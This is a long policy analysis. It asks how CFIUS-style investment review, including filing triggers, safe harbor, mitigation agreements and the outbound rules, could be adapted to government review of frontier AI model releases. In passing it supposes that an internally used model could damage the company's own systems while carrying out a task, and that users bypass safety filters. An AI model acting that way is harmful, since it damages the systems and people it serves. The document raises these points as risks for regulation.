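Intelligence agencies are less help in assessing the release of an AI model than in assessing a foreign fund's investment in an AI company, because the main unknown in a release is often the model itself, while in an investment it is usually the investor.

Intelligence agencies could supply facts that no test of the model would reveal. They might know that a foreign spy service is trying to recruit the developer's engineers, or that a terrorist group has a laboratory but lacks the knowledge to use it. They might also know how far rival developers have got. Delaying an American model for three months would achieve little if a Chinese company were a month away from publishing a comparable one, but if the nearest rival were two years behind, the delay could give hospitals and utilities time to repair their software.

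Only technical testing can show what the model can do. To learn whether it can break into a well-defended network, evaluators have to build such a network and let the model try. Intelligence agencies cannot answer that question with intercepted messages or well-placed informants when nobody outside the company has used the model.

Tests can also mislead. A model may fail a test because the evaluators gave it the wrong tools or too little time, and users may later get better results from it. A high score also does not show how many people would want to use the capability for harm. A reviewer who relied only on test results might worry most about a skill that no hostile group was seeking. Relying only on intelligence assessments might lead a reviewer to hold back a model that could not do what hostile groups wanted from it.

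Test results are easier to check than intelligence. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) endorses the criteria that a risk assessment be documented, reproducible, defensible and complete. A second team can run the same test on the same model and compare the results, but it usually cannot repeat a conversation with a secret source. If the test is classified, though, only officials with clearances can repeat it, so the developer and outside scientists have to trust the result.

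These differences suggest that an AI committee should not schedule its intelligence work as CFIUS does. CFIUS needs a new assessment for most deals because the investors differ. The people likely to misuse one frontier model are mostly the same ones who would misuse the next, so the Director could write one general assessment, update it every few months and add a short memorandum for each release. CFIUS already does something similar when an investor returns within a year and the Director supplies only basic threat information. Evaluators would still have to test every model.

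A shared general assessment would also save time. If intelligence analysts took the 30 days CFIUS allows them, they might finish just as the government's 30 days with a model under Executive Order 14409 ran out.

### The National Security Agency as tester and judge

Executive Order 14409 does not separate analysis from decision the way CFIUS does. Section 3 directs the Departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense (which the order calls the Department of War) to develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of AI models' cyber capabilities. Defense acts through the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks.

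The NSA Director also decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others. The order's wording is ambiguous and could mean that the Director sets the threshold for designation as well.

The NSA has a much smaller formal role in CFIUS's threat assessments. DoD lists it among 13 military intelligence bodies that send information to the Director of National Intelligence. Section 3 of the executive order does not name the Director, although it allows other agencies to take part "as appropriate". It also does not require anyone to collect the views of all the intelligence agencies, identify gaps in what they know or send the analysis to the intelligence committees in Congress.

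There is a reasonable case for giving one official both jobs. The people who built the benchmark probably understand best what a borderline score means. They can decide quickly, and fewer people need to see the classified details. Treasury and Homeland Security help design the test, which provides some check on the NSA. The stakes are also limited, because the framework is voluntary and the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. A designation is a finding that a model has advanced cyber capabilities, so it is closer to a threat assessment than to a decision to block a deal.

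One objection to the NSA's role is that the agency's own interests could bias its assessments. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so early access to a model that is good at hacking would be valuable to it. Developers who join the framework can give the government that access once a model is designated, which gives the NSA a reason to prefer a low threshold for designation. The agency could also err in the other direction, because an official who had approved the benchmark might be slow to admit that it had missed a dangerous capability. Outsiders would struggle to detect either mistake, since the benchmark is classified and the government shares its assessments with developers only as it sees fit. These incentives do not show that the NSA has designated any model wrongly.

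The combined role seems acceptable in a voluntary scheme, but it would be a mistake in a compulsory one. If Congress let the government delay or block releases, the testing agency should report its results and how confident it is in them. The Director of National Intelligence should describe who is likely to misuse the model, and a different official or committee should decide what to do. The Defense Department already divides its CFIUS work roughly this way. Its intelligence agencies send threat information to the Director of National Intelligence, while its acquisition staff prepare the department's position on the deal.

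A smaller change would help even under the present order. The NSA could record the threshold before testing a model and show it to the other two departments, so that nobody could change the threshold after seeing the score.

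## What brings a case to the committee

A deal can reach CFIUS because the parties choose to file it, because the law requires them to, or because the committee finds it and asks for a filing. Most filings in 2025 were probably voluntary, and the committee's own searches led to only about a dozen filings or requests for filings. An AI committee could use the same three routes, but Congress would first have to decide which event in a model's development or use the committee would review instead of a deal.

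### Why companies file when they need not

A deal that isn't filed with the committee never gains safe harbor from later review. Under *Finality of actions under section 721*, a regulation reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, any committee member can open a review for three years after such a deal closes. After that, only the chair can open one, in consultation with the other members, with no final deadline. The regulation rules out forced sales only for deals completed before August 23, 1988. In 2025 the President ordered a Chinese company to give up Jupiter Systems, which it had bought in 2020.

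A review after a deal closes also weakens the parties' position. Kirkland & Ellis point out that unwinding a completed deal costs far more than negotiating conditions beforehand, and that officials are no longer under pressure to finish by a closing date.

Filing a notice requires a fee and can take months. A declaration is free, but in 2025 the committee cleared only 92 of 140. It asked for a full notice in 36 cases, which usually adds several months, and reached no conclusion in 11. If a deal poses little security risk, the parties may reasonably skip the filing and accept a small chance of an inquiry later. Safe harbor probably appeals most to companies whose lawyers think the government might object.

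### When filing is mandatory

Two tests make a filing compulsory. Both concern American businesses that work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, the current text of the regulation, sets them out:

- **Critical technology.** The business makes or develops a critical technology, and it would need a US government authorization to export that technology to the investor. The test also looks at people and companies with large enough voting stakes in the investor.
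- **Foreign government.** The investor acquires a "substantial interest" in the business, and a foreign government has a substantial interest in the investor. Regulations define the term, but Congress excluded any voting interest below 10 percent.

The technology test can depend on who owns the buyer. In one of the regulation's examples, a company based in Country F buys an American manufacturer, and a citizen of Country G owns 25 percent of the buyer. The manufacturer could export its technology to Country F without a license but would need one for Country G, so the parties must file. For the European fund that wanted 9 percent of a California AI company, lawyers would have to check the fund's home country and then its larger owners. An AI model that needed no export authorization would not trigger this test, however capable it was.

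One exception covers certain funds under exclusively American management. Investors that CFIUS has exempted can also take control of a critical technology company without filing a declaration.

When filing is mandatory, the parties must submit either a declaration or a full notice at least 30 days before they complete the deal. They may complete it once the committee clears it, or even if the committee says it cannot reach a conclusion. Mandatory filing therefore gives officials time to act, but it is not a licensing system.

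The maximum penalty for failing to file is $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) raised the dollar figure from $250,000. CFIUS formally found two failures to file in 2025 and was still investigating others that companies had reported themselves. Kirkland & Ellis found no reported penalty for that year, so there is little evidence yet of how much the higher maximum deters violations.

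Of the 140 declarations that CFIUS assessed in 2025, 51 (just over a third) were mandatory, according to the parties' own statements. This count leaves out parties that met the requirement by filing a full notice, so the total number of mandatory filings may be higher.

CFIUS has already had to replace one of its triggers. Its early 2020 rules tied mandatory filing for critical technology to a list of industry codes. Later that year, according to the Federal Register, the committee replaced the codes with the export test. Some of the regulation's worked examples still refer to the old list. Drafters of an AI statute should expect similar revisions and let officials change the trigger by regulation.

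### How CFIUS finds deals that nobody filed

Section 721, codified in the U.S. Code, requires the committee to look for unfiled deals on which information is "reasonably available". CFIUS gets leads from other agencies, classified reporting, the press, commercial databases, members of the public and Congress. Some companies also report themselves.

In 2025 the committee identified thousands of potential cases and examined 90 closely. It opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. In two other cases, the parties filed after officials contacted them but before receiving a formal request.

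| Year | Official inquiries | Filings requested | Filed after contact, without a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 84 | 11 | 8 |
| 2023 | 60 | 13 | 3 |
| 2024 | 76 | 12 | 5 |
| 2025 | 62 | 9 | 2 |

Over the four years, a little over a fifth of inquiries led to a filing or a request for one. That could mean most suspicious deals are harmless or outside the committee's jurisdiction. The figures don't measure how many risky deals the committee missed.

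Officials usually begin an inquiry by sending a letter with questions about the deal, the investor and the American business. Since December 2024, they have been able to ask about security risks at this stage as well as about jurisdiction. They can also question third parties, such as banks, underwriters and service providers, and can issue a subpoena if necessary. Anyone who gives a materially false or incomplete answer to a formal written request can face a penalty of up to $5 million.

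One such inquiry ended in a presidential order. On April 30, 2024, EMCORE, a New Jersey aerospace and defense company, sold its digital chip business, including a semiconductor factory, to HieFo for only $2.92 million plus some liabilities. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation to Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip and Wafer* (2026) explains that HieFo, though a Delaware corporation, counted as a foreign person because a Chinese citizen controlled it.

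According to Debevoise & Plimpton's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026), HieFo filed only after the committee's team for unfiled deals had investigated the deal. CFIUS was concerned that HieFo could gain access to EMCORE's intellectual property and divert its indium phosphide chips from the United States. EMCORE's *A Brief Update Regarding Recent Headlines* reports that HieFo could not resolve the committee's concerns.

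On January 2, 2026, 20 months after the sale, the President ordered HieFo to give up the business within 180 days, unless CFIUS extended the deadline. The White House order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation*, also required HieFo to certify its compliance every week and open its premises to inspectors. HieFo had to destroy or transfer its copies of the intellectual property, and CFIUS could object to any proposed buyer.

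An order like this can recover a factory and its files, but not what the buyer's staff have already learned. The case also shows that the committee may review a deal even when the price is low. An AI committee would need to be just as willing to review small projects, because a small company can make a dangerous change to an existing model without spending much.

### What would count as an AI "transaction"

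A deal is a convenient trigger for review because the parties know about it, sign a dated contract and can postpone the closing. AI development has no single event with all of these features. Congress could require a filing when a developer starts a large training run, when tests show that a model has reached a specified capability, or when the developer begins using the model internally or releases it.

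The table shows how each option applies to three hard cases. The first involves fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset.

| Trigger | Model fine-tuned from open weights | Model used only inside the company | Capability found after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | No filing, since fine-tuning usually needs little computing power | Filing | No new filing |
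| Measured capability | Filing, if someone runs the test | Filing, if the developer runs the test | Filing |
| Internal use | Filing, but many harmless models would need one too | Filing | No new filing |
| Release | Filing, if the company releases its version | No filing | No new filing |

A filing at the start of training would give the government the most warning. Officials could ask who was training the model, where, and how well the company protected its weights. They could not test the model, because it would not exist yet. Any threshold based on computing power would also become outdated.

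A trigger based on a model's capabilities tracks the danger most closely, but it is harder to apply than CFIUS's export test. A chip company can look up its product on a control list, whereas an AI developer has to run experiments to find out what its model can do. If the duty to file began only after a bad test result, a developer could avoid it by not testing. Congress would therefore have to require specified tests at set points, such as at the end of training and before each major update. Developers would also need access to the tests. The benchmark planned under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so a company without access to it could not tell on its own whether its model had reached the threshold.

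A review triggered by release would miss a model used only inside the company, even though that model could still do harm. A foreign spy could steal the weights, or the model could damage the company's systems while carrying out a task. It could also help engineers build a more capable successor before any outsider had examined the first model.

"Internal use" needs a careful definition, because engineers start using a model as soon as they test it. A practical rule might be that internal use begins when the company gives the model to staff outside the development team or lets it act on systems the business depends on. At that point the law could require notice but not approval, as CFIUS does with mandatory declarations. If approval were required, the company might have to stop its research for weeks while officials examined a model it did not plan to sell.

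**A model fine-tuned from open weights.** Suppose a company with ten employees downloads a model and trains it on records of computer break-ins to build a tool for testing its clients' defenses. The new model is also much better than the original at attacking hospitals. The original developer may be abroad and unaware of the new version. The company knows what it did but may lack the skill or equipment to measure the danger.

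Requiring a filing from everyone who fine-tunes a model would overwhelm the committee with harmless cases. Congress could limit the duty to people who train a model for a listed dangerous purpose or learn from tests that it has a listed capability, but that would still miss careless developers. A better time to assess the risk is earlier, when the original developer proposes to publish the weights. Evaluators should then fine-tune the model to see how dangerous other people could make it.

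Section 721 is a partial guide to handling a capability found after a model's release. It treats a change in an existing investor's rights as a new covered transaction if the change could bring control or certain kinds of access. An AI law could similarly require a new filing if a developer connected a released model to powerful new tools, or published the weights of a model it had previously hosted.

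But sometimes users discover a capability when the developer has changed nothing, and CFIUS's approach to timing would not help in those cases. For mandatory filing, CFIUS generally decides whether a technology is critical as of an early date, such as the signing of a binding agreement. If the government adds the company's product to a control list between signing and closing, the parties do not have to file a declaration. That rule gives investors certainty, but an equivalent for AI would exempt the discoveries that officials most need to hear about. Developers should have to report a serious new capability within days of learning about it, whatever they knew at launch.

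No single trigger covers all three cases. A reasonable combination would first require the developer to file a short declaration before a large training run. If tests then showed a listed capability, the developer would notify the committee before internal use and submit to a full review before release. It would also have to report later discoveries for as long as it offered the model. Congress should also copy Section 721's coverage of arrangements designed to evade review. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the requirements by splitting one large training run among several subsidiaries.

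Large developers would have more paperwork under this system, though the first declaration could be as short as the five pages Congress intended for CFIUS. Most small companies would have nothing to file.

### Whether safe harbor would attract developers

The 90-minute order against Anthropic's Fable 5 gave developers a reason to want protection. They might accept a few weeks of review in exchange for a promise that officials would not suddenly restrict a model they had cleared.

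CFIUS's general promise not to reopen cleared deals would be too strong for AI. The committee can reopen a deal over false or incomplete information or a serious breach of a mitigation agreement, but not over a danger that nobody knew about at clearance. CFIUS accepts some risk with this limit, since an investor can grow closer to a foreign government later.

With an AI model, the facts are much more likely to change. Users may find a way around the safeguards, or new software may let the model finish tasks it failed in testing. If the developer had honestly reported all its results, CFIUS's rules would give the committee no ground to reopen the case, even if people had begun using the model to break into power stations.

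Such a rule could also discourage testing. A developer that tested less thoroughly would have fewer worrying results to disclose but would receive the same protection. The committee should therefore grant safe harbor only after specified tests, preferably with government evaluators running some of them.

A narrower safe harbor could cover only one version of a model, released on stated terms of access, and only the risks that reviewers had examined. If a serious new capability appeared, officials could reopen the case. A developer that had reported the capability promptly would face no penalty for the original release and would normally get a fixed period to repair the safeguards before officials could order a withdrawal. In an emergency, officials could suspend access without waiting for the repairs.

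This would be less valuable to a developer than CFIUS's safe harbor is to an investor, because the developer could still lose the right to sell its product. Large developers might accept it anyway, because they release models regularly, expect to deal with the same officials for years, and can often fix a hosted model without withdrawing it. A small company with one risky model would have much less reason to come forward. Safe harbor could make developers more cooperative in a mandatory system, but it probably could not replace the mandate.

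Clearance for open weights is practically final, whatever the statute provides. Safe harbor could still protect the developer from punishment if someone later found a new danger. But reviewers who knew they could not correct a mistake would have good reason to take longer and refuse more often.

### Finding models that nobody reported

CFIUS can find many deals in the press and in commercial databases. For example, EMCORE had announced the price of its sale to HieFo in a press release. Released AI models are at least as easy to find, and evaluators can test them without waiting for a filing. It is harder to find models that companies keep to themselves and fine-tuned versions that circulate among a few users.

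Companies that supply computing power would be the best source of information about large training runs. A cloud provider knows which customers have rented thousands of chips and for how long. CFIUS can question banks and service providers, and an AI statute could create a similar power to question cloud companies and chip sellers. But a supplier may know how much computing power a customer used without knowing what the customer trained. It would probably not notice a small fine-tuning job, and a developer with its own data centers would have no outside cloud provider to report its training runs.

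Whistleblowers could fill some of those gaps. An employee might know that managers had skipped a required test or used an unreported model internally. CFIUS already accepts tips from the public, but an AI committee would depend on them more, because an internal model may leave no public record. Congress would have to protect employees who reported violations, including those who had signed confidentiality agreements. Even then, the committee would hear only about companies where someone knew the rules and was willing to risk reporting a violation.

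Intelligence agencies would be most useful for learning about models developed abroad. They might discover that a foreign laboratory had stolen an American company's weights or was hiding a large training run. They would be a poor main source of information about American developers, partly because the law restricts their surveillance of Americans. An AI committee could get that information more directly by requiring companies to keep records and show them to inspectors.

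The committee would have to divide its effort by type of developer. Few companies can train a frontier model from scratch, so officials could keep a list of them and regularly ask each what it was training and using. Fine-tuned models are more like the thousands of unfiled deals that CFIUS identifies each year. Officials would need a quick automated test to pick out perhaps a hundred for closer study, and they would examine only the versions they could find.

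## Mitigation agreements and their enforcement

Mitigation agreements let CFIUS clear a risky deal on conditions that federal agencies then monitor, often for years. An AI committee could use much the same method for models that stay on their developers' servers. If a developer planned to publish a model's weights, the committee would have to settle nearly everything before the release.

### How CFIUS negotiates conditions

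After the risk analysis, the lead agency negotiates terms on the committee's behalf. The companies have limited room to refuse because Section 721 allows the committee to impose conditions without their consent. Most of the bargaining comes late. Parties withdrew 61 notices in 2025, 58 of them after the investigation had begun. In most cases, CFIUS had told the parties that the deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider the committee's terms.

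In April 2024 Treasury proposed giving companies three business days to respond to each set of proposed mitigation terms. According to the final rule in the Federal Register, several commenters said that three days was too short. Two of them added that the committee's drafts may not reflect a full understanding of the business, and another warned that companies might accept terms without proper analysis. Treasury partly conceded, and since December 26, 2024, the official who manages the committee's cases can set a deadline of three business days or more when a case seems to need one. The official can reject the notice if the companies miss the deadline. Treasury refused to set a deadline for the committee's own proposals because experts and staff from nine agencies contribute to them.

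CFIUS may accept an agreement only if it determines that the terms resolve the security concerns. It must consider whether the terms are likely to be effective, whether officials can verify compliance, and whether they can monitor and enforce the terms in practice. A fund's promise not to misuse what it learns about an AI company would probably not meet this standard, because nobody can observe whether the fund keeps it. A promise that the fund's director will enter the engineers' building only with written approval is better, because an inspector can compare the approvals with the visitor log.

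### The main kinds of condition

Access limits keep a foreign owner away from sensitive technology, data or buildings. An agreement might put certain files on a separate network or require the company to keep its equipment in the United States. In one 2024 case, the parties had promised to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary, but CFIUS found that they had not done so properly when the deal closed. They agreed to pay $18 million, part of which CFIUS could waive, and the foreign buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary.

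A security officer, approved by the government, works inside the company and oversees day-to-day compliance. A security director does a similar job on the board. Both depend on the owners leaving them in place. In another 2024 case, a company paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders organized the removal of all its independent directors, which left the security director's seat empty and the board's security committee defunct.

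Third-party monitors are outside firms that check compliance under a contract with the companies. The committee must make sure the monitor owes the companies no fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put their interests first. A monitor may still hope for more work from the company it checks, so government inspections remain useful.

Under a proxy board, the foreign investor keeps its shares but gives up control, because people acceptable to the committee exercise its voting rights. Kirkland & Ellis notes that the annual report for 2025 was the first to list proxy agreements among the committee's measures.

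Supply assurances address the danger that a new owner will stop making something the government needs. A company might promise to supply a radar part for ten years and to consult the Pentagon before closing the production line. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis has seen more of these agreements lately, with the Pentagon monitoring them.

### Who monitors an agreement, and how it ends

Since 2019 Treasury has appointed itself and at least one other agency to monitor each new agreement. The agencies need a plan that sets out who is responsible, how and how often they will check compliance, whether an outside firm will help, and what they will do if the company does not cooperate. During site visits, officials interview executives and ordinary employees, inspect records and test the controls on buildings and computer systems.

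| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices with mitigation measures | 25 | 25 |
| Notices cleared under an agreement | 16 | 15 |
| Agreements and conditions monitored at year's end | 242 | 234 |
| Site visits | 79 | 40 |
| Agreements and conditions substantially modified | 4 | 4 |
| Agreements and conditions terminated | 25 | 23 |
| Penalties reported | 5 | None |

The 25 notices CFIUS counted in each year include deals that went ahead under lasting conditions, as well as cases with temporary measures during a review or conditions on companies that were abandoning a deal.

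Officials visited at most about a third of the companies under agreements in 2024 and about a sixth in 2025. Most oversight therefore has to come from company reports, outside auditors and security officers.

An agreement ends under its own terms or when the committee terminates it. Its conditions bind later owners, so selling the company does not end it. The chair and the head of the lead agency must periodically review each agreement and end or change it if the threat no longer justifies it. At the recent rate of about 24 terminations a year, ending the agreements now in force would take roughly ten years.

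### T-Mobile and the penalties of 2024

The largest penalty in the committee's history came from a failure to protect data. T-Mobile, whose majority owner is Deutsche Telekom of Germany, signed an agreement with CFIUS in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 the company did not take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorized access to certain sensitive data. It also found that T-Mobile reported some incidents late, which delayed the committee's investigation, and that the violations harmed national security. The committee issued a notice of penalty in 2023 and settled the case in 2024 for $60 million.

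T-Mobile gave a milder account, reported in Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024). The company blamed technical problems while combining its systems with Sprint's. It said the incidents affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, the data never left the law enforcement community, and it reported the matter promptly. CFIUS disputed that the reporting was prompt, but its public summary does not include the evidence needed to determine which account is correct.

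Both accounts describe an ordinary technical project that went wrong at a company that had promised to protect its data, not a foreign owner trying to steal secrets. AI developers change their systems constantly, so an AI committee should expect many breaches of its agreements to happen this way. The case was also slow, and the penalty was announced about three years after the last violation.

CFIUS reported five penalties for 2024, four for breaches of agreements and one for false statements in a notice. The false statements included forged documents and signatures, and CFIUS fined the party $1.25 million, then the maximum. For smaller breaches, it often sends a letter that records the violation without a fine. Companies have received such letters for letting protected information leave a segregated network or failing to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property. CFIUS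 can also agree with a company on a plan to fix the violation, reopen its review of the deal, ask a court for an injunction, or require the company to file its future covered transactions for up to five years.

Until December 2024, the maximum penalty for breaching an agreement was $250,000 or the value of the deal, whichever was greater. A new rule then raised the $250,000 to $5 million. The increase matters mainly for small deals, such as HieFo's $2.92 million purchase of EMCORE's chip business, where the price would otherwise limit the fine. Agreements signed before the rule took effect keep the old maximum, and they probably make up more than 200 of the 234 agreements the committee was monitoring at the end of 2025.

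The 2025 report discloses no penalties, and the committee's enforcement page lists none for that year. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warns that this does not prove there were none. A single year without penalties would be weak evidence about enforcement in any case, since the page lists only nine penalties since 2018 and none from 2020 to 2022.

### The policy against open-ended agreements

In February 2025, Trump (2025), in *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy*, promised to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries, which include China and Russia. The memorandum also called for agreements in general to consist of concrete actions that companies can complete within a set time. A requirement to sell a subsidiary within six months would fit this policy, but an indefinite duty to submit annual audits would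 not.

The law firm Morgan Lewis' *President Issues National Security Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025) suggested that the government might review and terminate existing agreements as a result of the policy. Terminations have not risen so far. The committee terminated 23 agreements in 2025, two fewer than in the year before the policy. The total number of agreements fell from 242 to 234, which Pillsbury thinks may reflect early efforts to carry out the policy, but a fall of eight is small when about two dozen agreements end every year.

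New conditions had become less common before the memorandum. According to the National Law Review, CFIUS imposed mitigation in 18 percent of notices in 2023 and about 12 percent in 2024. The share was again about 12 percent in 2025.

The drop in site visits from 79 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 is harder to interpret. Kirkland & Ellis attribute it mainly to three lapses in government funding, but only one of these fell in 2025 and it lasted about six weeks, so it probably explains only part of the drop. The 2024 figure may have been unusually high, because Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Carried Out More Site Visits in FY24* (2025) gives 43 visits for 2023.

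The types of condition also look much the same, with the measures CFIUS listed for 2025 still including annual reports, independent audits and outside monitors. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share with veto rights, is also open-ended, even though the buyer came from an allied country. On this evidence, the policy had not changed the committee's practice much by the end of 2025. The length of new agreements and the investors' home countries would be a better test, but the annual report does not include the terms of individual agreements.

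### Conditions on an AI model

The policy would be a poor guide for AI. A developer can finish some tasks before launch, such as fixing a known flaw, but it must protect a model's weights for as long as they are dangerous.

CFIUS has no standard conditions for releasing a model, so the table below adapts measures from its annual reports and from the sample list that accompanies the CFIUS risk matrix.

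| Condition on a hosted model | Nearest CFIUS measure | What someone could check | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Government non-objection before certain changes | Which customers had access at each stage | CAISI, using account records |
| Vetted users | Access for authorized people only | Identity checks on a sample of accounts | An outside auditor |
| Security for weights | Controls on access to buildings and systems | Who can copy the files, and whether a test attack succeeds | NSA or Homeland Security staff on site |
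| Continued testing | Periodic source code reviews and testing | Whether the current version still passes | CAISI |
| Incident reports | Reports of actual or suspected violations | Whether the developer's logs show incidents it left out | An outside monitor with access to the logs |

Staged release would be the easiest mitigation measure to verify. A developer might give a model to 50 hospitals and power companies, open it to business customers after 60 days, and offer it to the public later. Officials could object before each step. Developers already know how to do this, as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 show. An inspector would still have to look for customers who resell access or build the model into a public product.

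Vetting users takes more preparation. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order against foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If shutting down was the only way to comply, the order effectively banned the models. A committee should confirm that a vetting system exists before relying on one. Auditors could then test it by trying to open accounts with false papers.

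Securing model weights is the closest match to what CFIUS does now, since its monitors already check who can enter a building or log in to a system. They could count the employees who can copy the weights, and could hire specialists to try to steal them, but they could not prove that nobody had ever taken a copy.

During continued testing, the model that CAISI tests might differ from the one customers use, because developers often update their models. A monitor inside the company could confirm that the weights are the same by comparing digital fingerprints (short codes computed from the files). The developer would also have to disclose changes to its filters and to the tools it connects to the model, because these changes can make a model more or less dangerous without altering its weights.

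Incident reporting would be the hardest condition to check, because inspectors would have to find incidents that the company had not reported. T-Mobile's dispute with CFIUS was partly about when the company reported incidents, and an AI statute should avoid that argument by setting a deadline in hours and defining what counts as an incident. Monitors could compare the reports with a sample of logs and complaints from customers or employees. Reading the logs would expose users' private conversations, so the agreement should also restrict what monitors may see and keep.

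Even a condition that officials can verify may not be effective. An inspector can easily confirm that a developer runs a filter on every request about dangerous viruses, but users may find a way around the filter a week later. For CFIUS, keeping a director out of a laboratory usually achieves most of the condition's purpose. An AI committee would more often have to set conditions on results, such as how many of a tester's attempts get past the filter, and require the developer to restrict access if the results worsened.

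Fines would need a new basis too, because a model release has no purchase price. A $5 million maximum might deter a company with ten employees but have little effect on a large developer. Congress could tie the maximum to revenue from the model, with a fixed minimum for models that earn nothing. The power to halt access to a model would probably deter a large developer more than either kind of fine.

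### What officials can undo

A forced sale is the final remedy in a CFIUS case, and it can be slow. In 2023 the committee fined one party $200,000 and another $100,000 for missing divestment deadlines in their agreements. The Chinese owner of Jupiter Systems failed to comply with the President's July 2025 order to sell, and the Justice Department sued. Kirkland & Ellis reports that a federal court granted a preliminary injunction to move the sale forward, but the case was still in progress in August 2026. During such a delay, the owner may learn things it will still know after the sale.

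A developer can withdraw hosted access much faster, as Anthropic did in June. But users keep any code or instructions they have already obtained, and a thief who has copied the weights can still use them. Withdrawal also hurts harmless customers, so officials should be able to order narrower measures, such as switching off one tool or suspending one group of accounts.

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) make this point in *Beyond the Binary*, but they also credit open-weight models with enabling research and broadening access to powerful tools, so refusing a release would mean losing those benefits.

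An example with invented numbers illustrates how the form of release affects the standard for approval. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that reviewers have missed a serious danger in a model, that users would discover it after a month, and that the model would remain useful to criminals for two years. With hosted access, officials could stop the harm after the first month, so the expected exposure is 5 percent of one month, or 0.05 months. With published weights, it is 5 percent of 24 months, or 1.2 months. To bring that down to 0.05 months, reviewers would have to reduce the chance of a missed danger to about 0.2 percent. The gap would shrink if another developer soon published a similar model. Unless that happened, the same test results could justify hosted access but not publication.

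For a hosted model, the committee could therefore approve a limited release with some questions open and tighten or relax the conditions as evidence came in. For open weights, the important conditions would have to come first:

- The developer offers the model as a hosted service for several months before publishing the weights.
- Evaluators retrain a copy with its safeguards removed and measure what it can then do.
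- If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer gives the makers of widely used software time to repair theirs.
- If one capability remains too dangerous, the developer publishes a weaker version.

The hosted period and the retraining tests detect different risks. Months of ordinary use can reveal unexpected abilities and common kinds of misuse, but hosted users normally cannot remove the safeguards the way the owner of a downloaded copy can.

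After publication, the committee could still require the developer to report new dangers, warn likely victims and help them defend themselves. It could also forbid the developer from publishing a more dangerous update. License terms could prohibit harmful uses, but criminals would ignore them. Khawam argues that export controls can still work for open-weight models if the government applies them at the right "chokepoints". Large cloud companies might be one, since officials could ask them not to run a particular model. This would not stop someone with enough hardware from running it at home.

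Strict conditions on American developers could also shift users to foreign models. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would spread Chinese models worldwide and probably not slow China's progress. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also opposes a ban, but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Setting conditions before publication is consistent with this second position, provided the committee waives the required months of hosted access when people can already download an equally capable model.

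## Fixed rules compared with case-by-case review

CFIUS judges each foreign investment on its own facts. The government has instead used fixed rules since January 2025 for American investments in Chinese technology companies. These outbound investment rules list the deals investors may not make and the deals they must report. Investors judge their own deals without a committee's approval, and Treasury can punish them if they judge wrongly. Congress could regulate frontier models in the same way, by publishing the conditions for a release and leaving each developer to decide whether its model meets them.

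### How the outbound rules work

President Joe Biden ordered the program in August 2023, and Treasury issued the rules in October 2024. US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), known as Part 850 from its place in the federal regulations, binds American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organized under American law, and anyone in the United States.

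The rules cover only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and only AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. A company counts as Chinese if it has its legal home, headquarters or main place of business in China, or if Chinese persons own at least half of it. The rules apply to private share purchases, some loans, joint ventures and new subsidiaries, but not to most purchases of publicly traded stock.

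Americans cannot easily get around the rules by working through a foreign company. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* notes that Americans have duties concerning foreign entities they control and may not knowingly direct a foreign fund into a deal that would be illegal for an American. An American partner at a London fund, for example, would have to stay out of the fund's decision on such a deal.

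Investors must make a reasonable inquiry before they commit. In practice, their lawyers ask the Chinese company what it makes and who uses it, compare the answers with public sources, and write the company's assurances into the contract. An investor who ignores warning signs can be liable for what it should have known. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Outbound Investment Regulations*, the penalties are the same as for breaking American sanctions. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the deal, and Treasury can order the investor to sell.

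If an outbound investment requires only a notice, the investor has until 30 days after closing to file it. Investors file a CFIUS declaration to get a response, but they file an outbound notice only to provide information. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposal for new rules, counts about 100 notices in the program's first 21 months, while CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025 alone. The low number of notices could mean that investors have stopped investing in Chinese AI and chips, or that some of them are not reporting their deals.

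For AI, the rules combine computing-power thresholds with tests based on use. The National Law Review and JD Supra's *Final Rule Implementing U.S. Outbound Investments Restrictions Goes into Effect* summarize most of them.

| AI system that the Chinese company develops | Result for the American investor |
|---|---|
| Training took more than 10^25 operations | Ban |
| Training took more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Ban |
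| Exclusively designed, or intended, for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Ban |
| Designed for one of those uses among others | Notice |
| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | Notice |
| Training took more than 10^23 operations | Notice |
| Anything else | No duty |

Suppose an American venture fund is considering three Chinese companies:

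- A company in Shenzhen has trained a general chatbot with 4 × 10^23 operations. The fund can invest at once and send Treasury a notice within 30 days of closing.
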